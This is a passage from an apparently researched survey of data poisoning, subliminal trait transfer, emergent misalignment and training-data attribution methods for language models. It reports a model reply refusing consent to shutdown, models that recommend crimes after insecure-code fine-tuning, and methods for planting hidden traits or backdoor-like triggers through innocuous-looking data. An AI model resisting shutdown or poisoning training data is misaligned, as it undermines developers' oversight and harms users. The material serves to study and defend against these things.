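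Earlier attacks on image classifiers used this principle. In gradient matching, the attacker slightly alters some training images so that training on them pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of a target image. The altered images keep their correct labels and look normal. A related line of work began in 2017, when Koh and Liang presented a way to estimate how altering one training input would change a model's predictions. In 2020, Fang and colleagues used influence estimates to design fake ratings that made a recommender system promote chosen items.

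### Infusion

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied Koh and Liang's idea to larger models. The method estimates which existing training examples most affect a chosen output, then calculates small changes to those examples that should make the output more likely. The attacker needs full access to a model similar to the target.

Infusion worked well on images. The researchers trained a small classifier on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and altered 100 of them. They ran 2,000 trials, using each of the ten classes in turn as the target for each of 200 test pictures. The target's probability rose in every trial, by an average of 23 percentage points. In 1,800 trials the model had not originally chosen the target, and in 547 of these (30 per cent) it switched to the target. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Inserting 100 mislabelled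 copies of the test picture worked better than Infusion, but an inspector could easily spot those copies.

These trials retrained the classifier for only the last of its ten epochs. When Rosser and colleagues retrained it for longer, the effect generally shrank. Changes calculated on one type of network sometimes worked on another, but usually less well.

The effect on language models was much weaker. The researchers tried to make an 8-million-parameter model, trained on simple children's stories, predict one animal word in place of another. In each of 90 trials, they altered 100 of the last 64,000 stories and repeated the final 1,000 training steps. The target animal generally gained more probability than other animals, but the model's ranking of the two words changed at only about 0.1 per cent of positions.

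The altered stories were also easy to notice. About a tenth of the tokens had changed, and the paper's example, a story about a spinning birdcage, had become partly nonsense. The attacker's aim in that trial was to make the model predict "cat" instead of "bee", but the altered story mentioned bees more and cats less than the original, so a reader could not have guessed that aim.

In a separate test with simple letter ciphers, the method mainly strengthened wrong answers to which the model already gave a fairly high probability. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that such attacks would persist through full pretraining or later training.

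Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got stronger results with language models by rewriting the answers in training examples. They used influence estimates to choose 2.5 per cent of a fine-tuning dataset, then tried to make four models more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their answers with ones that declined to answer had a much larger effect, and worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way. The influence estimates helped identify which examples to rewrite, but the new answers openly showed the intended behaviour.

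### Traits in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025, needs no specially calculated changes to the text. The researchers instruct a language model, called the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune a student, usually another copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, leaving out the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

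*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cloud's team found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, but not when the teacher and student started from independently chosen parameters.

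A simpler experiment used handwritten digits. The teacher network had outputs for recognising digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training on digits changed the extra outputs only because they shared parameters with the digit outputs. A student with the same starting parameters then learned to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and became able to recognise digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses this with the framework that Ren applied to language models, treating the noise image as the updating example and a real digit as the observing example.

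### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation, which makes three main assumptions:

- The teacher and student have the same architecture and start from the same parameters.
- The teacher takes one small gradient step on some task, such as making "cat" more likely.
- The student takes one small step of plain gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs.

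Under these assumptions, the inner product of the student's and teacher's parameter changes is positive or zero, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. If the inner product is positive and the steps are small enough, the student also improves at the teacher's task, even though it never trained on it.

The proof is short if the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let *d* be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the table of slopes that shows how the outputs on the student's training input respond to each parameter. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about J*d*. With a learning rate of η, this gives:

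student's change ≈ η × Jᵀ(J*d*)

(student's change) · *d* ≈ η × |J*d*|²

A square cannot be negative, even with the probability-dependent weights it includes for softmax outputs and the usual loss. The teacher's step went downhill on its own loss, so any small enough step with a positive inner product with *d* also lowers that loss.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0 shows how this works. Its score for "cat" is *a*, and its score on a number prompt is *a* + *b*. The teacher trains on cats, which raises *a* to 0.1 and therefore its number score to 0.1. The student then takes one step towards that number score. Both parameters affect the score equally, so with a learning rate of 0.5 each rises to 0.05. The student's score for "cat" is now 0.05, half the teacher's gain, although it trained only on numbers. If the student had been a different model, with a "cat" score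 of *a* − *b*, the same step would have left that score at 0.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect is zero if the teacher's change does not alter its outputs on the student's inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the student's first step. Later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change only if the slopes in J do not change too much. Training the teacher further makes the signal clearer at first, but can eventually reduce how much of the change is recoverable. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) follows the digit experiment over many steps with 100 random seeds and attributes the student's learning to alignment that continued beyond the first step.

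The theorem also does not directly cover the usual language-model experiment, in which the teacher has the same parameters as the original model and differs only in its instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar vector.

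When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the lists, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the student's own shift along its learned vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. In tests of 16 animals in each of three models, when the steering vector could not make the model favour an animal, the student generally did not learn to favour it either.

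### How much can one list of numbers do?

The theorem describes a student trained on the teacher's full output probabilities. In the number experiments, the student is usually trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled, which *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* considers the more surprising case. The gradient from sampled tokens equals the gradient from the full probabilities on average, apart from the effects of filtering, but any one list contains a lot of random variation.

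Suppose that each list pushes the student towards "cat" by 0.01 on average, with a random variation of about 1 in either direction. A single list would raise the probability of "cat" only slightly more often than it lowered it. Over 10,000 lists, the consistent pushes would add up to 100, but the random variation would typically be about 100 too. Over a million lists, the consistent pushes would add up to 10,000 and the random variation would typically be about 1,000, so the trait would be clear. These figures are invented, but Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component along the steering direction in the gradients from steered data.

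The student needs fewer texts when it is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that, with this training, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90 per cent as much transfer as 20,000 texts. This still took many gradient steps. None of these experiments shows that one ordinary-looking list of numbers can plant a noticeable preference.

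### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued that it is. The rank of LoRA's added parameters limits how many independent directions the update can have. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on 10,000 number lists at various ranks, and also trained all the original parameters. For the animals that transferred, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. "Cat" peaked at rank 8 and "eagle" at rank 64, while "dolphin" did not transfer. Training all the parameters produced no effect.

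The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. With no system prompt in the test, the student's figure was 12.9 per cent. Another student, trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers with that prompt and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default.

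When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA parameters only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The prompt acted much like a backdoor trigger, even though nobody had designed it as one. An auditor who tested such a model with a different prompt could miss the trait.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, disputed the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but the best learning rate depends on the rank. When Feng adjusted it, the trait transferred at low ranks with 10,000 lists, but still not at high ranks or with full fine-tuning, which needed more data. With 250,000 lists, the trait transferred at every rank, and full fine-tuning came close to the same results as its dataset grew towards a million lists.

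Adding new lists increased transfer more than repeating the same ones. At high ranks, training on 10,000 lists for up to 40 epochs produced less transfer than two epochs on 25,800 lists. We would expect this if random variation hides the signal, because repeating a list also repeats its variation. Feng suggests more specifically that only a few positions distinguish one trait from another, and that new lists supply more of them.

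Feng also measured the probability of "cat" directly during a full fine-tuning run on 500,000 lists. The probability rose steadily from the start, but the model almost never produced "cat" in the first thousand steps. The usual sampling method excludes very unlikely tokens, so a test based only on the model's answers would have missed this early rise.

Tang and colleagues found further evidence that the effect does not depend on LoRA. They trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with plain gradient descent, and the preference still transferred, though this took a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Blank and colleagues had concluded that plain gradient descent does not work, because a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominate each step.

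These results do not contradict the theorem, because it does not specify how large the effect must be and can hold even if no effect is measurable at one learning rate. Nief and colleagues do not discuss the theorem, and their criticism applies to how reliably the effect appears in practice. Feng's results suggest that the effect depends on the learning rate and the amount of data, and that it is not specific to LoRA.

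### Do the two models need the same starting point?

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough under its assumptions, but not that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary, because the student must share the internal structure that turned the teacher's preference into a pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained many students with different settings and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

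| Teacher and student | Students with a higher target probability than every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19 | 0.8 |

A shared starting point greatly increases transfer, but some occurs without it. Among pairs that shared neither property, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

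Part of the signal in the number lists was fairly simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four versions of OLMo-1B. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

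When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text had no references to the target animal, but the student was also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing those names greatly reduced the transfer. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Text that looks unrelated can therefore come with a related training signal, which a check of the text alone would miss.

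### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on many other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers depended strongly on the questions used, at 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

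When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, it no longer suggested that the assistant meant harm, and the broad change largely disappeared. Unlike subliminal learning, where texts affect each other despite having no apparent connection, this result shows that nearly identical texts can have different effects.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training on bad advice or code changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. One is that the bad examples act as evidence about the kind of author the model should imitate, which affects its output on every subject. The other is that training on the narrow task happens to change parameters that also affect other behaviour.

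To test them, Nadaf looked for a representation of the author's character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the model's activations defined a persona subspace, a small set of directions related to who seems to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and found that their subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

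Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow domain while removing the persona subspace from its activations throughout training. The first three rows of the table come from one training setup and the last two from another that trained fewer parameters.

| Intervention during training | Broadly misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0 |
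| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5 |
| None, with fewer trainable parameters | 26.7 |
| Persona subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6 |

Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Together with the first three rows, this is strong evidence that these activation directions can cause the behaviour in this model. The result favours the explanation based on the author's character, because the subspace existed before the harmful training.

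Removing the same directions from the weight gradient made no difference. Nadaf suggests that the parameter changes responsible lie elsewhere, even though they affect behaviour through the persona subspace. So finding the activations that carry a behaviour may not be enough to identify the parameter updates that produce it.

The intervention that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. The share of answers showing the trained behaviour fell from 90.2 per cent to zero. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether the subspace represents misalignment in particular or any bad character the model might need to portray. When the subspace was removed only after training, misalignment fell by about 36 per cent, so other parts of the model may also contribute to it by then.

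All these results come from one model, fine-tuned with LoRA. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment often fails to appear in other open models.

### What the first gradient step shows

Nadaf also calculated how far the first Adam step of training on insecure code would raise the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, for each of a set of unrelated questions. Insecure code had a stronger effect than the same code with an educational purpose on 69 per cent of the questions, but the average difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two had in common.

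This links emergent misalignment to a single training step, but not to a single example, because Nadaf used the gradient for a dataset. The broad change that Betley and colleagues observed also came from training on thousands of examples. The first step also did not reliably predict how the models would answer later. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the educational version.

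This measure would also be a poor way to find dangerous data, because an auditor who ranked datasets by it would flag harmless chat ahead of insecure code. A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed more strongly towards the misaligned answers (cosine similarity 0.0233) than one on insecure code did (0.0192).

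## How can an unwanted output be traced to the examples behind it?

Suppose a model tells customers that the bakery opens at nine, and the developer wants to know which training texts taught it that. The one-step formula estimates how a training step on one text will change the model's confidence in an output. Tracing works backwards from the output to find which past steps made it more likely. The main tool is still the inner product of two gradients, but the investigator has to apply it to millions of past steps, and later training may have reversed the effects of some of them. Most tracing methods work with the output's loss, its negative log-probability, which falls as confidence rises.

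### Adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts with a model that trains on one example at a time. If we measured the output's loss before and after every step, we could attribute each change to the example used in that step. Over a whole training run, the changes attributed to the examples would add up exactly to the total change in loss.

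Developers cannot keep such records for an output that comes to light only after training. The method, TracIn, therefore estimates each change with the earlier rule for small steps, written here in terms of losses:

fall in the output's loss ≈ learning rate × (gradient of the output's loss · gradient of the training example's loss)

TracIn adds this up over every step that used the example, dividing by the batch size. Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, but they do save copies at intervals, called checkpoints, and the practical version of TracIn uses those:

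TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of [learning rate × (gradient of the output's loss · gradient of the example's loss)]

Examples with positive scores are proponents of the output, and those with negative scores are opponents.

The practical version treats the model as if it had trained on each example once between checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also matters. Garima and colleagues found that, for a small classifier of handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss levels off.

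TracIn can score any text, including one the model never trained on. For such a text, the score estimates how training on it would have affected the output. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether a high-scoring text was in the training data.

### Estimating the effect of removal

TracIn credits an example with the changes made at the training steps that used it, even if later steps undid them. An influence function estimates how the finished model would differ if it had been trained without the example. Influence functions come from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning.

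The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the average loss over *n* examples, where the slope is zero. Suppose we increase one example's weight by a small amount ε. Its gradient, *g*, pulls the parameters away from the minimum until the pull of the training set as a whole balances it:

H × (change in parameters) + ε × *g* = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It gives the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move, which is the curvature of the loss. Solving for the change in parameters gives −ε × H⁻¹*g*. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/*n*. If *q* is the gradient of the output's loss, then:

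rise in the output's loss after removal ≈ (1/*n*) × *q* · H⁻¹*g*

This is the TracIn product with the inverse Hessian inserted. With this sign, a positive score means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in the output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives positive scores the same meaning.

The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal. The more examples depend on a parameter keeping its value, the more sharply the loss curves around that value, and the less the same pull from removing one example shifts the parameter.

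### Three pages, two rankings

Suppose a model has two parameters. The first affects its answers about shop opening times in general, and thousands of pages constrain it, so its curvature is 10. The second affects only answers about this bakery, and its curvature is 1. The gradient of the output "nine" is (1, 1). The table compares three training pages. The TracIn scores use one checkpoint and a learning rate of 1, and the influence function scores leave out the factor of 1/*n*.

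| Training page | Gradient | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general guide to shop hours | (3, 0) | 3 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| B: list of local shops, including the bakery | (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/10 + 1 = 1.1 |
| C: page about the bakery | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

TracIn ranks the pages A, B, C, and the influence function ranks them C, B, A. Page A did the most to make the output more likely during training, but thousands of other pages would keep the first parameter near its present value if A were removed. A developer who wants to change the answer by deleting one page should delete C.

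### Curvature for billions of parameters

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10<sup>18</sup> entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. An investigator can save some of the work by multiplying the inverse Hessian by the output's gradient once, then taking the inner product of the result with each training gradient. Koh and Liang approximated that multiplication with an iterative method, but each iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of iterations.

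*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller Hessian. It then approximates each Hessian by combining two tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the directions that the two tables define, which corrects some of the error.

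Large networks also break the assumptions of the derivation, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score as describing how the parameters would change if the example had slightly more weight but the model had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions. In practice, this means adding a constant, called damping, to every curvature, which can change the ranking. With a damping of 10 in the bakery example, the curvatures become 20 and 11, and the scores are 0.150 for A, 0.141 for B and 0.136 for C, so the influence function now agrees with TracIn.

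Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, where the previous largest had 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an assistant refuses consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the reply but were related in theme. The most influential came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

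Larger models showed the same shift towards abstract connections in programming, mathematics and transfer between languages. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of texts. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer, so "Seven is when the bakery opens" would have little influence on whether a model completes "The bakery opens at" with "seven".

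Grosse and colleagues' search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data and only some of the layers. They also analysed pretrained models, but the shutdown reply came from an assistant that had been trained further, so the effect of that further training cannot be determined from their results.

### Searching a whole corpus

Computing the gradients of all the training texts also takes a lot of processing, and storing them is even harder because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the original entries. Inner products between the short lists are close to those between the full gradients, so an investigator can compute the lists once and reuse them for every output. *TRAK* (2023) uses this technique and averages its scores over several trained models.

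*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used projected gradients to trace factual answers in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages in a pretraining set of 160 billion tokens, without first narrowing the candidates by shared words. Its largest model was smaller than the largest one in the 2023 study, but the search covered all of the model's pretraining data.

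### Differentiating through the training run

TracIn ignores how later training steps affect a change made at an earlier one, and the influence function assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids both simplifications by calculating the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight, through every step of training.

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the output's loss at the final parameters. At each earlier step, it reloads the model's state and works out how strongly a small change to the parameters at that point would have affected the final loss. Under plain gradient descent, an example's contribution at a step is the learning rate times the inner product of this sensitivity with the example's gradient. TracIn uses the same formula but replaces the sensitivity with the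 gradient of the output's loss at that step, so it leaves out the effect of later training.

Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies an earlier change by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). In the bakery example, with a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves a change to the first parameter but reduces a change to the second by only 5 per cent. If the model trained on all three pages in its final step, their contributions are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.5, as in TracIn. If it trained on them ten steps earlier, the ratio is about 0.003 : 0.60 : 0.90, and page C ranks first, as it does under the influence function.

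*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single such calculation can also predict the effect of removing any group of examples, because the predicted effects of the individual examples add up. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent samples of Gemma-2B's fine-tuning data, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, but were less accurate when they removed more. They held the starting parameters and data order fixed, so the result applies to one particular model, not to the average over many possible training runs.

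Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard procedures often do not. One remedy is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the data used in those steps. Attackers can use the same derivatives to poison data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, used them to select useful training data and also to alter data so that a model became less accurate.

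### Training on the output instead

A faster approach is to train on the unwanted output and measure how the loss on each training text changes. This works because, for one small step of plain gradient descent, training on text X changes the loss on text Y by as much as training on Y changes the loss on X. Both changes depend on the inner product of the two texts' gradients, which is the same in either order. (This is consistent with the asymmetry that Ren found between digits, which concerned the probabilities of other labels.) The approach needs only the loss of each training text, which takes much less compute than its gradient.

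*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* trains two copies of the original model on the generated text, one for ten steps that make the text more likely and the other for ten steps that make it less likely. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. The steps are smaller for parameters that matter more to the training data in general, which limits damage to unrelated abilities and plays a similar role to the inverse Hessian in influence functions.

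The researchers tested the new method on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. To judge a ranking, they took one training step on its top texts and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. On Wikipedia, BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, did better when only the top text was used, changing the probability by 159 per cent against 134 for the new method. With the top 20 texts, the new method was slightly ahead, at 77 per cent against 68. On the literary texts, where the aim was to trace style, the new method's top 20 changed the probability by 471 per cent, compared with 104 for BM25 and 43 for random texts.

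This test favours methods that estimate the effect of a single training step, and it counts a fall in probability as a success just as much as a rise. The researchers also removed the top-ranked texts and retrained the model, and the loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed the texts ranked highest by other methods. Retraining comes closer to showing whether those texts caused the output, but the researchers did it for only four outputs.

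### Comparing internal representations

A gradient with billions of entries contains a lot of noise. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead use the model's hidden states, its activations at each layer. For each example, their method joins two short vectors from one layer. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, which shows how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the training example's joined vector and that of the unwanted output.

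The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of harmful examples. When the new method traced the models' harmful answers to training examples, 98 to 100 per cent of its 100 top-ranked examples were harmful. For the best competing method, the figure was 43 to 56 per cent. In a test with a planted backdoor, almost all the examples the new method found were planted ones, while no other method exceeded 10 per cent.

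A high score here means the method picked out the planted group. Harmful requests resemble one another and differ from ordinary instructions, so comparing prompts might be enough to separate the two, whether or not each example contributed to the answer.

### Teaching a model to label its sources

A developer can build tracing into training. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset its own tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example twice, once as normal and once with a marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The trained model behaves normally unless a developer puts the marker before a prompt, in which case it adds a dataset's tag after its answer. The marker works like a backdoor trigger that the developer has planted for a useful purpose.

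Mo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B with five datasets, four used for instruction tuning and one for reinforcement learning. On held-out questions, the models gave the right dataset tag about 96 per cent of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to match answers to datasets, scored about 98 per cent. The classifier had no part in producing the answers, so high accuracy does not require access to what caused them. The tag may only show which dataset an answer resembles, which is not always the dataset the model learned it from.

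The tags identify whole datasets rather than individual examples. Mo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that complex behaviours usually come from a dataset's general patterns, and that developers tend to remove or reweight data by source. But the approach cannot help with a model that is already trained, or with a few poisoned pages inside a dataset that the developer trusts.

### Searching for the exact words

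When a model reproduces training text word for word, an investigator can search the training data for that text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this across trillions of tokens. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the range left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons. The system finds the longest stretches of the output that occur verbatim in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents with BM25.

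Small edits make this kind of search less reliable. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so the search can match only short fragments of a long passage, and many documents share those fragments. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

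A training text that matches an output may not have caused it. The match may be a common phrase that the model learned from thousands of other pages, or it may be in a part of the output that is irrelevant to the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent were in its decisions. The search could find sources for some of the wording, but it revealed almost nothing about why the model reached its verdicts.

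A document on the right subject may not contain the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles, then tested search methods with "anti-documents". These keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts that answer the question. A search based on resemblance tends to rank them highly. The researchers trained their ranking method to prefer documents that support the answer, but a supporting document is not necessarily the one the model learned the answer from.

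### A copied passage

Suppose a model reproduces a paragraph from the private letter that mentions the bakery. An exact search finds the paragraph in a forum post, an archived copy of the forum and a news article. According to the developer's records, all three pages remained in the training data after filtering.

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) predicts a model's loss during training by letting an example multiply the remaining loss as well as subtract from it. We can use the same idea to see how much each copy of the paragraph matters. Suppose the paragraph's loss starts at 100 and each of three copies cuts it to a tenth, so that it falls to 10, then 1, then 0.1. If we credit each copy with the drop in loss at its own training step, the copies get 90, 9 and 0.9, purely because of their order. Removing any one copy would leave a final loss of 1 instead of 0.1, so each has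 a removal effect of 0.9. Removing all three would raise the final loss by 99.9, far more than the 2.7 we get by adding their separate effects.

| Copies removed | Final loss | Probability of the whole paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 100 | effectively zero |

Guu and colleagues point out that influence functions divide credit evenly among redundant examples, so a hundred texts that teach something important can each rank below one text that teaches something minor. An investigator should therefore group the copies before assigning credit.

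Gradient methods can also miss memorised text. A token's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict it, so scores from the final checkpoint can be low for the text the model learned best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* avoids this by replacing the log-probability with the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. It also counts only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, because the evidence often lies in a few words and averaging over the whole text hides it. For the letter, exact search is simpler, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised the paragraph or could have predicted it anyway.

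### A harmful habit

Suppose a fine-tuned assistant often tells people to stop taking their prescribed medicine. The wording changes each time, so searching the training data for exact matches finds only stock phrases. The investigator needs a method that uses gradients or representations, and has to decide what to trace.

An investigator who traces only the harmful answer may mostly find examples that taught the model to write fluent health advice. The influence formula works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, so the investigator can instead trace the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of a safe answer to the same question. Suppose the gradients of the two log-probabilities are (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first parameter affects health advice in general. Their difference is (0, 2). The table shows the inner products for two training examples.

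| Training example | Gradient | Harmful answer alone | Harmful minus safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sensible health advice | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Reply that mocks a doctor's instructions | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The subtraction removes what the two answers have in common and ranks the mocking reply first. The method can still fail, as Nadaf's similar comparison did when it ranked ordinary chat ahead of insecure code.

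A habit such as giving harmful advice shows up in many answers, so the investigator should trace a range of them and look for training examples that rank highly for most. The result will usually be a group of examples rather than a single one. To test the group, the developer can retrain the model once without it and once without a random group of the same size, then compare how often the two versions give harmful advice on new questions. If removing the group makes no difference, it may still have contributed, since other examples could teach the same habit.

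Reading the top-ranked examples is a useful check when the habit is visible in them. If the habit came from texts like the number lists in subliminal learning, a reader would find nothing wrong with them, and the developer would have to check by retraining instead.

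## How well do the traces hold up, and do they find planted examples?

A tracing method always returns a ranking of training examples, whether or not those at the top contributed to the output. Researchers can test a ranking by retraining the model without the top-ranked examples, by predicting the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, or by planting examples and checking whether the method finds them.

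### What each test can show

Auditors want to know whether an output depends on particular training texts. The closest test is to retrain the model once without the top-ranked texts and once without a random group of the same size. If the model still produces the output without the top-ranked texts, the ranking is not necessarily wrong. The test also doesn't measure the accuracy of the rest of the ranking.

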